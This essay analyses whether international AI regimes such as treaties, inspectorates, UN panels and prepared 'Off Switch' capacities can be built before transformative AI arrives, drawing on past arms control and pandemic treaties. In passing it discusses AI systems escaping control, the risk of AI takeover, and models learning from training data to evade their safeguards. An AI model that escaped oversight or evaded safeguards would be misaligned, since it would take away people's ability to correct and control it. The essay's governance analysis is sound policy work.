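Some of the delay before a treaty enters into force can be the negotiators' choice. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident needed only three states and a wait of 30 days to enter into force, and states could bind themselves by signature alone, without going back to parliament. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and a wait of 180 days, and its text ruled out entry into force in the first two years. The 65th ratification came after 3.8 years, and the wait added another half year. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators set its starting date as 1 January 1989, provided that enough of the countries consuming the chemicals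 had joined by then.

A treaty that needs few ratifications can enter into force without binding the states that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others. China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. An AI treaty could likewise enter into force on schedule with five or fifty parties, but without the United States or China it would leave a large share of frontier development outside its rules.

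The Council of Europe's AI convention shows that a low ratification threshold helps little when governments are in no hurry. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. According to LexBlog, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026.

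The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from member states. All 27 EU countries are members, but none has signed separately. Unless others join, the three ratifications will have to come from 15 signatories, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if four more signatories had ratified by 10 December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature.

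Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests two reasons for the delay in ratification. The first is that ratifying may require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries, a legal review or new domestic law. The second is that ratification would start the work of a Conference of the Parties, where member governments would interpret the convention and monitor how they apply it. Until the treaty is in force, a government that signs gets credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty without being monitored. Signing still has some legal force, because a signatory must not defeat the purpose of a treaty before deciding whether to ratify it.

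Parliaments can move much faster than this. The Council of Europe also hosts a convention creating a commission to handle compensation claims for Russia's war against Ukraine. Thirty-five states and the EU signed it on 16 December 2025, the day it opened for signature. By early May, less than five months later, the lower house of the Irish parliament had approved it, making Ireland the fifth country to ratify, as Європейська правда's *Парламент Ірландії ратифікував Конвенцію про створення компенсаційної комісії для України* (2026) reported. The comparison is imperfect because parliamentary approval may come before the formal deposit that counts in law, and a convention aimed at Russia places fewer demands on the ratifying states' own companies. But it suggests that parliamentary procedure alone does not explain two years of waiting.

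### A treaty in force and a regime that works

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s while running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Until then, they had concentrated on the sites and material that governments declared to them. In 1992, their samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. That was 22 years after the treaty entered into force, longer than any step in the table. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state has to accept it separately.

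A new regime might not need another 22 years. Its designers could copy the wider access from the start, and inspectors now know to look beyond what a state declares. It is less clear whether governments would agree to that much intrusion at the outset, and insisting on it could lengthen the negotiation.

The other regimes have similar weak points. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. The procedure designed for hidden stocks therefore remained untested, although inspectors routinely monitored the destruction of declared ones. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported in 2018 that CFC-11, a banned chemical, was being emitted again, and traced much of it to eastern China. They could detect the cheating because the gas had spread around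 the world, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

Verification can also sometimes begin before a treaty is in force. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban already detects explosions, although the treaty has never taken effect.

The AI convention would not control dangerous AI even if it were fully ratified. According to the Council of Europe, it does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development, except where testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its Conference of the Parties consists of government representatives rather than inspectors, and would review implementation and make recommendations.

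Parties can also choose how to apply the convention to private companies. Norway has committed to applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply them through its existing AI Act. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) sees the flexible, technology-neutral principles as a strength but expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effect. For someone worried about superintelligence, the date this convention enters into force is very weak evidence about B.

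### The UN bodies, and the speed of doing without a treaty

The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue came together much faster, in 22 months. In September 2024 states agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration, to create both. The General Assembly set them up by resolution in August 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study*. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the Dialogue met in Geneva.

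A resolution needs no ratification, a step that has already taken the AI convention more than two years. The General Assembly can create a panel by resolution, but it cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors. The speed with which the two bodies were created is therefore evidence of how quickly states can set up a discussion, but only weak evidence of how quickly they could set up an inspectorate.

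Both are now working, judged by the modest tasks that states gave them. The panel has to assess evidence every year, and its first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. On the fast forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher might appear that same year. The panel itself has warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported.

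Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired one of the Dialogue's sessions, spoke of 170 countries attending, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Costa Rica's co-chair proposed that before the 2027 meeting governments work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and testing in more languages. This work would help inspectors one day, since two countries cannot compare incidents that they define differently. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys described how hard it is to agree even on terms. When his company tried to use AI to match one set of rules to another, it found that "transparency" means explainable models in an international standard but logs and other evidence in the EU's law.

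The Dialogue may not be a first step towards an inspectorate, however. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, told the same session that it was "not a top-down platform" and that it aimed to connect different national approaches without merging them into a single model. A gradualist can hope that such a forum will grow into something stronger. But nobody has given it the task of inspection, so counting it as the start of B for a regime with inspectors assumes that growth.

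The Carnegie Endowment paper made its pessimistic prediction about negotiating and ratifying AI treaties in March 2024. The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention less than two months later, on 17 May, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The prediction has held up better for ratification. Preparatory work on the treaty began in 2019, and seven years later it is still not binding on any party.

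### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments began work on the Pandemic Agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it is an important test of whether an emergency shortens B. National leaders called for a treaty in March 2021, and formal talks began in February 2022. The World Health Assembly adopted the text on 20 May 2025, two years after the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over.

States adopted the WHO pandemic agreement before settling one of its hardest bargains, which negotiators left to an annex. The annex covers a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make from them. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Negotiators did not finish it in time for the World Health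 Assembly of May 2026 and asked for up to another year.

In September, WHO member states were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what countries must do when they find one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported growing convergence and a calm atmosphere, but no consensus. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published after the November round, gives May 2027 as the target.

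If states meet the deadline for the pandemic annex, they will have negotiated for more than five years before anyone can sign the agreement, which then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Chernobyl led to two treaties within a year, while COVID-19 has so far led to none in force, so a crisis does not reliably produce a quick regime. What the treaties require probably matters more than how alarmed governments are. The nuclear accident conventions mostly require governments to tell one another about an accident and to help on request, and the IAEA had published guidelines on both before the explosion. The pandemic annex would divide valuable goods between rich and poor countries. An AI treaty that restricted the leading companies, or promised other countries a share of the benefits, would be more like the annex.

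### The treaties that never reach the table

A table of successful regimes makes B look shorter than it is, because it leaves out failed negotiations, which have no date of entry into force. Diplomats agreed in 1995 on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but the negotiations have hardly begun. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention started the same year and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. States began formal talks on a nuclear test ban treaty in 1994 and opened it for signature in 1996, but it is still not in force.

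Adding these three cases, as well as the Pandemic Agreement and the AI convention, to the five regimes with a median of 3.6 years gives ten cases. An unfinished case counts as "at least this long", which is how statisticians treat a patient who is still alive when a survival study ends. Only four of the ten entered into force within five years of the start of talks, or of Eisenhower's speech in the IAEA's case. A fifth, the AI convention, could come close to five years only if the missing ratifications arrived almost at once. The median for all ten is therefore at least about five years, and it rises above 17 if the two current efforts also fail.

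Fast cases can also mislead, because the count often starts after much of the work is done. The IAEA took 11 years if one counts from 1946, when the United States proposed a much stronger international authority over atomic energy, the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused it. The IAEA looks quicker if one counts from 1953, but it began with far weaker powers than the Baruch Plan had proposed. The nine months of talks on the Montreal Protocol followed the 1985 Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on the ozone layer that had itself been under negotiation since 1982. The ozone case partly supports the gradualists, since the weak framework came first and the binding limits followed quickly.

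The table might also overstate B. Famous arms control treaties are among the hardest agreements that states negotiate, and many routine agreements get no attention because nobody fights over them. How long past negotiations took also depended on how much governments wanted a result. The chemical weapons talks dragged on through the 1980s and finished soon after the Cold War ended, although inspection had not become technically easier.

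A large random sample of negotiations, including failures, would be much better evidence than ten hand-picked cases. These ten can show that bringing a treaty into force does not have to take decades, but not how likely the next one is to be quick, so four out of ten should not be used as an estimate of P(B ≤ T).

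## Do short timelines defeat step-by-step building?

Neither the forecasts nor the record of past treaties gives a firm figure for T or B. This uncertainty helps the gradualists, because AI might arrive late enough for a slow regime to be ready. They can also argue that early steps make later ones faster, that agreements can slow AI down, that AI can speed up diplomacy, and that political obstacles hold treaties back more than lack of time does.

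### Nobody knows the date

Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving before year 3, a 30% chance between years 3 and 10, a 30% chance between years 10 and 25, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. A regime ready in year 3 would then have an 80% chance of being in time, compared with 50% for one ready in year 10 and 20% for one ready in year 25.

So a ten-year project can be worth starting even if there is a 50% chance that AI arrives first. But working faster still helps. If AI is equally likely to arrive in any year within each period, cutting the lead time from 25 years to 10 raises the chance of finishing before AI arrives by two percentage points for each year saved. Cutting it from 10 years to 3 raises that chance by more than four points for each year saved.

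These percentages slightly overstate how often the regime would be useful, because in some of the "later or never" cases transformative AI never comes and the regime is not needed. If it never comes in half of those cases, a ten-year regime is both needed and in time in 40% of cases.

The example also shows when a weak first stage is worthwhile. Suppose that a weak regime is ready in year 3 and is worth a fraction q of the full one, which is ready in year 10. The two together are worth

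0.5 + 0.3q,

compared with 0.5 for the full regime alone. A first stage worth a fifth of the full regime (q = 0.2) therefore adds 0.06. But if building it delays the full regime by about four years, that gain disappears. Going step by step is better than going straight to the full regime only if the early steps don't hold up the later ones much.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce benefits, such as a book, keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it will remain their best option about half the time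 once they allow for AI timelines.

Ord also warns governments against picking whichever plausible date is most convenient, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, which probably won't happen until the events are upon them.

Ord's argument is less reassuring for treaties than for books. By his median forecast, a regime that states began building in 2026 and finished in 2038 would have an even chance of being too late. He also thinks governments should do more to hedge against advanced AI arriving early. A broad forecast can still include a large chance that it arrives soon. Ord's example of a broad forecast, by Kokotajlo, has a median of 2030 for top-expert-dominating AI, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier.

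Efforts may also do more good in some futures than in others. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* weights each period by the importance of the decisions people will make in it and by how much one person's work could affect them. The essay triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. Its reasons are that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes soon, and that it is easier to tell which companies and governments will matter.

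These weights can reverse a decision. The essay's example is a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective afterwards. The degree is worthwhile before adjusting for leverage, but not after.

Similar weights can be applied to the illustration, with 3 for arrival before year 3, 1 for years 3 to 10, and 1/3 for anything later:

| Regime ready in | Chance of being in time | Share of weighted value it can reach |
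|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 80% | 44% |
| Year 10 | 50% | 16% |
| Year 25 | 20% | 6% |

More than half of the weighted value now falls in the first three years, and none of the older regimes with inspectors made its first inspection in that time. Anyone who accepts these weights should therefore put most of their effort into measures that need no new regime, and the rest into shortening B.

However, the weights are weak evidence. The essay says they may be totally wrong, and they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question. They also measure what one more person can achieve, which may be more when few people are working on a problem. That doesn't make an international inspectorate easier to build, and it may be harder to build in a hurry. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before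 2030.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives more weight to the middle period. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is by 2027, mainly because the earlier date carries a greater risk that a few people will seize most of the power. Cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

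The note concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research becomes automated in two to ten years. Researchers and policymakers who can act immediately should favour the early part of that range, and funders the later part. In the illustration, the middle period is when a regime ready in year 3 does better than one ready in year 10. So this view also supports building institutions faster rather than giving up on them.

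### Early stages make later ones quicker

A scientific panel or a testing network may be useful even if it doesn't stop anything dangerous itself, because it produces trained staff, shared measurements and personal contacts that a stronger body will need. Chesterman and Hall make this case for their proposed agency. They point out that it would build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which already brings national AI institutes together to develop shared ways of testing models. The agency would give that work a permanent home and extend it to poorer countries.

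There is a precedent from the Cold War. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union helped advance arms control agreements by working together on nuclear verification methods. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Their 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests entered into force in 1990. Relations between the countries were also improving quickly, so the experiment was not the only cause.

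Early stages also give people a chance to correct mistakes. Watney gives an example from AI safety in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Two or three years ago, specialists favoured including AI alignment research in models' training data so that models would learn what people wanted from them. Many now lean against this, because the same research can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A treaty that had required the earlier practice might have made models more dangerous.

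But an early stage that produces useful inputs for later stages saves time only if it shortens them by more than the time it takes, or if work on them goes on at the same time. In the ozone case, a weak framework treaty came before the binding limits, and nobody knows whether states could have agreed on the limits sooner if they had begun with them.

The kind of experience matters too. Chesterman and Hall's proposed agency would not license every model, and its staff would mostly learn to evaluate systems that companies hand over. They would learn much less about finding secret training runs. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq turned out to lack the equivalent skill of finding a hidden nuclear program.

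Membership raises another difficulty. Chesterman and Hall think Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could start without the great powers. They call the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but do not want them to hold up the process at the start.

How much such a coalition could achieve depends on the goal. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, distinguish two kinds. If a goal requires n commitments and the parties have made m of them, its degree of success S is

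- m/n for a linear goal, and
- 1 if m = n, and otherwise 0, for an all-or-nothing goal.

The benefit of shared testing standards grows roughly linearly, since each country that joins adds something. Preventing superintelligence is close to all-or-nothing among the states that could build it, because most of the benefit is lost if nine out of ten stop and the tenth carries on.

So a coalition of the willing could make considerable progress on standards while barely affecting the danger that makes short timelines frightening. It might have more influence through trade, since Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory that advanced AI chips depend on, although Chesterman and Hall do not suggest restricting trade in either.

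Watney, who heads public policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, believes in learning by trial and error but accepts much of the objection that it is too slow. He notes that governments had about a quarter of a century to build the main nuclear institutions and expects them to have far less time for AI. A decade of learning may have to fit into a few years. He suggests setting up technical bodies outside government that could join it later, and giving two or three organisations the same mission so that they can try different approaches at once. This would allow the experimentation that gradualists value without requiring each stage to finish before the next begins.

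### Agreements can move the deadline

An early agreement could make T longer, though the objection assumes that governments have no control over it. People in the field call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, either temporarily or to a set rate.

Suppose AI would arrive in year T at the current pace, and an agreement that takes effect in year a cuts progress to a fraction r of that pace. The new arrival date is

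T′ = a + (T − a) / r.

If the pace of AI progress halves from year 1, AI that would have arrived in year 3 arrives in year 5. A regime that is ready in year 10 would be in time for any AI that would otherwise have arrived after year 5.5. In the illustration, this raises the regime's chance of being in time from 50% to about 69%. If the slowdown begins in year 3, the chance still rises to 65%, although the slowdown comes too late in the 20% of cases where AI has already arrived.

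That is a large gain from a fairly simple measure, and there is some evidence that limiting computing power could produce it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, as a function of two things: the computation that developers use in training and the quality of their algorithms. Finding better algorithms also takes computation, because researchers need it to run experiments. If both uses grow in step, then

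growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research computation,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth in computation would therefore halve the growth in the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, which implied that growth would slow from about 2028. They forecast that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the existing trend suggested.

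As a check, they compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training computation roughly as the model predicts, but the researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

The model treats computation as the only input to better algorithms, so it leaves out the possibility that most worries people with short timelines, which is that automated researchers could speed up progress without more computation. If they can, a limit on computation will delay progress less than the model suggests. The forecast dates also already look too late. At the rate of growth reported in November 2026, AI would be able to do month-long tasks by mid-2027.

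A slowdown might also be partly temporary. If companies keep buying chips while an agreement limits their training runs, they could quickly make up some of the lost progress once the agreement ends.

The more basic difficulty is that a slowdown agreement would also take time to put in place. To have much effect, it must bind the leading developers, and rivals will want to verify each other's compliance. Those are most of the things the full regime would have to do. The early agreements states have reached on AI, such as the Council of Europe's convention and the UN's scientific panel, do not limit the pace of development.

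An agreement among a few companies and two governments could still be reached much faster than a global treaty, and it might rest on rough checks at first. A gradualist who relies on this argument therefore has to put the slowdown near the start of the programme. If the slowdown comes after years of dialogue and standard-setting, it may come too late to gain any time.

### AI could speed up diplomacy

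If AI can speed up research, perhaps it can also help diplomats write and negotiate treaties faster. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that AI could process the huge amounts of information in a negotiation between many parties. Secure AI systems might also examine sensitive data and report only what the parties have agreed to reveal, which would make monitoring easier to accept.

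Some foreign policy specialists expect large changes from AI. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security imagines AIs starting a negotiation and humans settling the final pieces. He also expects AI to help monitor ceasefires and analyse satellite images. The evidence so far is much more modest than these predictions.

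The closest thing to a real test took place in Bonn in July 2025, when climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI to prepare their positions. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), the negotiators reported that the system cut their coordination time by 60%, and 91% said it gave them insights they would otherwise have missed. The founders of the start-up that supplied the system wrote the article, and the figures come from feedback after the sessions. The negotiators were also only preparing for talks, so the result is little evidence of how quickly opposing sides could reach agreement.

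People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* describes a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The article also cites a 2024 review of many experiments, which found that people working with AI did well at creating content but very poorly at making decisions. Both results involve older models. Still, the second suggests that AI may help more with drafting a treaty, which is mostly creating content, than with agreeing to one, which is a decision.

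Experiments on mediation provide similar evidence. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI playing the angry buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none. The AI mediator reduced the sellers' negative emotions, but the human mediators did not. The AI mediator also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

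Yet the parties walked away without a deal almost as often with an AI mediator (47% of cases) as with a human mediator (58%) or none (54%), and these differences could easily have arisen by chance. The mediators also knew how much each side valued each issue, which governments usually hide from one another.

Other studies found small or mixed effects. In an experiment on multiparty negotiations, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI advisers, AI coaches and AI delegates that acted for a person. None of the three had a statistically significant effect on groups' results after correcting for multiple comparisons, although the delegates' effect came close.

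Benac and colleagues tested game methods on a climate negotiation exercise and on artificial games. Their results varied in the same way, with no method performing best throughout. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with human negotiators and found that better models did not negotiate better. That may not be true of later models.

The most encouraging result concerns citizens. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews work on the "Habermas Machine", an AI system that writes statements meant to win support across a divided group. The system found common ground better than human mediators did, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Its developers thought its main advantage was saving time and serving many people at once. But the participants could change their minds freely, whereas diplomats have instructions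 from their government and may lack the authority to accept a statement that everyone in the room likes.

Even a real saving might not shorten B by much. Suppose AI cuts coordination time by 60%, as the negotiators in Bonn reported, and coordination takes up a quarter of a ten-year lead time. The regime would then be ready 1.5 years sooner, which in the illustration raises its chance of being in time from 50% to about 56%. That would be worth having, but 8.5 years would remain, including the time governments spend deciding what they are willing to give up.

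Diplomats may also be slow to hand over sensitive work to AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the age of AI agents* raises unsolved problems of confidentiality and of who is responsible when an AI analysis is wrong. It also warns that delegations using similar tools may start to frame issues the same way, which would narrow the range of views.

None of these experiments tested whether AI could help inspectors detect violations. Such help might be AI's most useful contribution, since better monitoring could make governments willing to accept an agreement they would otherwise refuse.

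### The obstacle is politics

Another reply is that the obstacle is governments' unwillingness, not a lack of time. Governments can act quickly when they want to, but the most important ones do not currently want a binding AI treaty.

Leicht argues that the United States has little to gain from a treaty. American companies make most frontier models, and the country controls much of the chip supply, so a treaty without it would achieve little. But if Washington wanted to restrict AI, it could do most of that under its own law. It has no domestic standard it wants other countries to copy, and it has been unwilling to make even small concessions to allies. It may want manufacturing, military bases or intelligence from them, but it does not need their help to regulate AI.

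Leicht does not think other countries can fill the gap. American officials would distrust a process led by China, and countries that joined it might lose access to American chips and models. The middle powers have little leverage over the two leaders, and a proposal from them could look like an attempt to catch up. This argument directly challenges Chesterman and Hall's coalition.

Inspection makes agreement harder still, because it could expose the secrets that give each side its advantage. Wilkinson and colleagues report that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. They also describe a wider retreat from regulation, with the EU focusing more on competitiveness and Britain on American investment. The UN has little power to override governments. It also tends to decide by consensus,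 which Chatham House warns could limit any AI agreement to the weak terms that every government will accept.

If this is right, the objection is weaker. Drafting faster will not help if nobody intends to sign. Lack of political will is an even bigger obstacle for people who want to go straight to a binding ban, because a ban would require the leading powers to give up more than a scientific panel would.

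But time also affects political will. Leicht points out that governments' views of AI may change several times during a long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about products. Once AI became a major political issue, leaders reopened compromises officials had already reached, and the Act almost failed.

If there is a 20% chance each year that a change of priorities wrecks the talks, three-year negotiations have about a 51% chance of surviving (0.8³), and ten-year negotiations have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). The 20% figure is invented, but any steady risk of this kind makes a longer process more likely to fail.

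Lack of will also lengthens A, the time governments take to decide that they want a regime. Work on B starts only after that, so in this respect the argument about politics strengthens the objection.

The two arguments fit together more closely if governments act only once the danger is obvious. Call the time between their decision and the arrival of dangerous AI the warning time, W = T − A. The regime is then in time only if

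B ≤ W.

If governments decide to build a regime two years before dangerous AI arrives, and the regime takes four years to build, it will be late whether that AI comes in 2028 or 2048. Long timelines help only if governments use the extra years, or if slower progress toward dangerous AI gives them more warning.

Nobody knows how long W will be. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that political attention to AI seemed likely to change within 24 months. If the crisis they expect to break the deadlock came years before AI could escape control, there might be enough time for a treaty. If the crisis were itself the loss of control, W would be close to zero.

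Their case studies also give the gradualists some support, because they found that responses to a crisis work best when governments can use existing institutions, technical experts and monitoring systems. Leicht is more doubtful, since he expects heads of government to decide at emergency summits, with hastily assembled advisers. But even he wants narrow proposals ready for them. On either view, what governments do before they are willing to sign a treaty can change how long B is once they are.

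### What is left of the objection

Early institutions may still be useful if timelines are short. Even with the illustrative numbers, a ten-year programme has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and an early agreement that halved the pace of AI development would improve those odds considerably.

The objection is much stronger against doing the steps strictly in order. A programme that waits for a scientific consensus before it builds trust, and for trust before it works on inspection, leaves inspection, the slowest and most contested work, until last. If governments become willing to act only late, they will begin that work with almost no warning time left.

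The objection also remains strong for the earliest arrival dates. If AI comes within three years, an inspectorate that states have not yet agreed to build will almost certainly be late, even with better drafting tools or a larger coalition of middle powers.

A gradualist can accept both points and still defend the UN's panel or a shared testing network. They would have to argue that these bodies shorten B or lengthen T, which depends on what their staff work on over the next few years. Testing models to a common standard would help inspectors a little, but working out how to check a data centre without learning its owner's secrets would help them more. Governments could fund that work before any of them had agreed to let inspectors in.

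## What does it mean to prepare now and activate later?

A *dormant capacity* is a legal text, technical system, body or power that people prepare in advance and use only after a later decision. For example, governments could fund a way to check data centres before any of them had agreed to inspections. *Activation* is the step that puts the capacity into force. A *trigger* is a condition, agreed in advance, that starts the prepared measures when it is met, or at least prompts a decision on them.

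Preparing in this way resembles buying a financial option. The buyer pays a small sum now for the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and can let the right lapse. Governments would likewise prepare now so that they could act fast later, without committing to act. But the buyer can exercise a share option alone, while an international regime for AI works only if several rivals agree to activate it.

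### When the option is worth its price

Let B₁ be the part of the lead time B that governments can complete before they decide to establish a regime, and B₂ the part that must wait for that decision. Without preparation, the regime is ready in time only if B ≤ W, where W is the warning time. If governments have already completed B₁, they need only B₂ ≤ W.

Suppose that p is the chance that AI turns out to need the regime, V is what a timely regime is worth, and K is the cost of preparing it and keeping it ready. Preparing is then worthwhile if

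p × [P(W ≥ B₂) − P(W ≥ B)] × V > K.

Suppose B is six years and governments can do four years of the work in advance. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the regime will be needed for AI. If it is needed, governments have a 40% chance of at least two years' warning, but only a 10% chance of at least six. The warning time, W, counts as zero if they never decide to act. Preparation then raises the chance that the regime is both needed and ready in time from 5% to 20%, so it is worth up to 15% of V.

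According to the formula, the option is worth having under four conditions. The lead time has to be long, because governments that could build a regime in a few months would lose little by waiting. The need has to be uncertain, because governments should build the regime and activate it at once if they know AI requires it, and spend the money on something else if they know it never will. Upkeep has to be low, because the wait may last for years and K grows throughout. Finally, governments must be able to decide in time. In the example, preparation achieves nothing if they have less than two years' warning.

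Preparing also has to be better than acting now. Suppose governments could restrict AI today, early enough to be safe, and that unnecessary restrictions would cause a loss of C. Restricting now helps in the 30% of cases (0.5 × 0.6) where the regime is needed and the warning is too short even for a prepared one. It causes that loss in the 50% of cases where the regime is never needed. Acting now is therefore better if 0.3V > 0.5C, that is, if C is less than 60% of V.

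Much of the disagreement among supporters of preparation is about how C compares with V. People who think human survival is at stake usually put C far below V, and they settle for preparation because governments won't restrict AI yet. People who expect enormous benefits from AI put C much higher, and they favor preparation because they want to wait before restricting AI.

### The main proposals

An early version of this idea came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. In September 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met governance experts, including Xue Lan, for three days in Venice. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they were looking for ways to enforce the red lines for AI development set out at an earlier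 meeting in Beijing.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges states to agree on preparations for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale", so they would not have to settle the argument about timelines first. Under emergency preparedness agreements, national safety authorities would register models, report incidents, set tripwires (warning signs that call for a response) and draw up contingency plans. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that each state adopted a minimum set of measures.

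Only part of this would wait to be activated. Registration and incident reporting would start immediately, and developers would have to make a quantitative case that any model above a set capability threshold was safe before deploying it. The participants also kept some of the gradualist order, with national authorities and a global contingency plan coming first and a regime to prevent the development of catastrophically dangerous models following "in the longer term".

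MIRI's researchers want the option to cover much more. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. It would have to work in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping control, and support a moratorium that might last decades. They consider the ability to support a moratorium key, because stopping a single rogue system would not give researchers time to make the next one safe.

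Barnett and Scher do not ask for an immediate halt, since they saw too little political will for one. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of AI escaping control should want an Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They themselves expect to need it, and are much more uncertain about when governments will agree to a halt than about whether AI will require one. Their rough guess is that building the switch would take "months or more" if world leaders decided on it tomorrow. The switch's detailed design is among the roughly 400 research questions they list.

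Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply the idea to national governments. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. They set the bar at a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how society should best handle them.
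3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the AI exists.

They therefore conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well. Developers would report safety information to the government and publish their safety policies. Governments would test models, protect whistleblowers, help companies guard against theft and hire more experts than current rules require. Some rules could be "if-then" commitments, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs.

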